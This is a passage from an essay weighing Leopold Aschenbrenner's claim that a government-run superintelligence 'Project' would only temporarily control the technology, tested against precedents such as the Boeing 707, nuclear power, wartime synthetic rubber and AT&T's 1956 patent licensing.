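Aschenbrenner tells libertarians that The Project's control would be temporary. He expects the government to keep the military uses of superintelligence and enforce safety rules, while a "private, pluralistic, market-based" economy flourishes around the civilian uses. His main precedents are nuclear power and Boeing's 707 airliner.

Boeing is a poor precedent because it was always a private company. It also spent about $16 million of its own money on the prototype that led to the 707. Its history shows that a contractor can use military experience in civilian products, but not that a government will give up a technology it controls.

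Nuclear power is a closer match. The government did let private companies into the industry, but slowly, and the first full-scale American plant didn't open until 1957, 12 years after the bomb. OODA Loop treats the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime plants and laboratories in 1946, as a warning against nationalization. The commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because those duties conflicted.

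The government's military choices also affected the private industry that followed. The economic historian Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that reactors cooled by ordinary water came to dominate partly because the US Navy had developed them for submarines, although other designs might have been better for power plants. Aschenbrenner blames environmentalists for ending the growth of nuclear power, but high costs and construction delays were also major causes. If The Project chose one way of building AI for military reasons, later companies might inherit it too.

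Synthetic rubber is a better precedent for his argument. Japan cut off most of America's natural rubber supply in the Second World War, so the government paid for dozens of synthetic rubber plants and had private companies run them. It sold most of the plants to industry in 1955, but that was ten years after the war, and synthetic rubber could not make its owner much more powerful than everyone else.

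Patel asked why people with superintelligence would trade with anyone else. If The Project already had robot factories, fusion reactors and technology decades ahead, it would need little from outside companies and workers. Economists' partial answer is that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But if robots can make more robots cheaply, people may earn very little for work that robots can also do. Aschenbrenner admitted he did not know how the economy would distribute the benefits and said, "That'll be rough."

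A similar problem could arise among private companies if one of them got superintelligence first. The Project would make it worse by deciding in advance who got the technology. When asked who would sell it afterward, Aschenbrenner named Google, Microsoft and the AI labs, which would already be part of the Project. Public-choice theorists expect this kind of favoritism.

Foreign customers might also hesitate to trust American labs that had spent years inside a military project. Ball said that when he worked in the White House, he told foreign governments worried about America's changing politics to think of themselves as dealing with Microsoft, not Washington. Chinese technology companies have trouble winning the same trust because the Chinese government is known to treat them as military assets.

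The promise would be more believable if Congress put it into law before The Project began. The law could require The Project to license its civilian discoveries to any qualified American company, including companies outside The Project. AT&T accepted a similar requirement in a 1956 antitrust settlement, when it agreed to license nearly 8,000 existing patents for free, including those on the transistor. Such a rule would not help with discoveries that officials considered too dangerous to share. Officials could describe almost any AI discovery that way, because a single model can help design both a medicine and a biological weapon.
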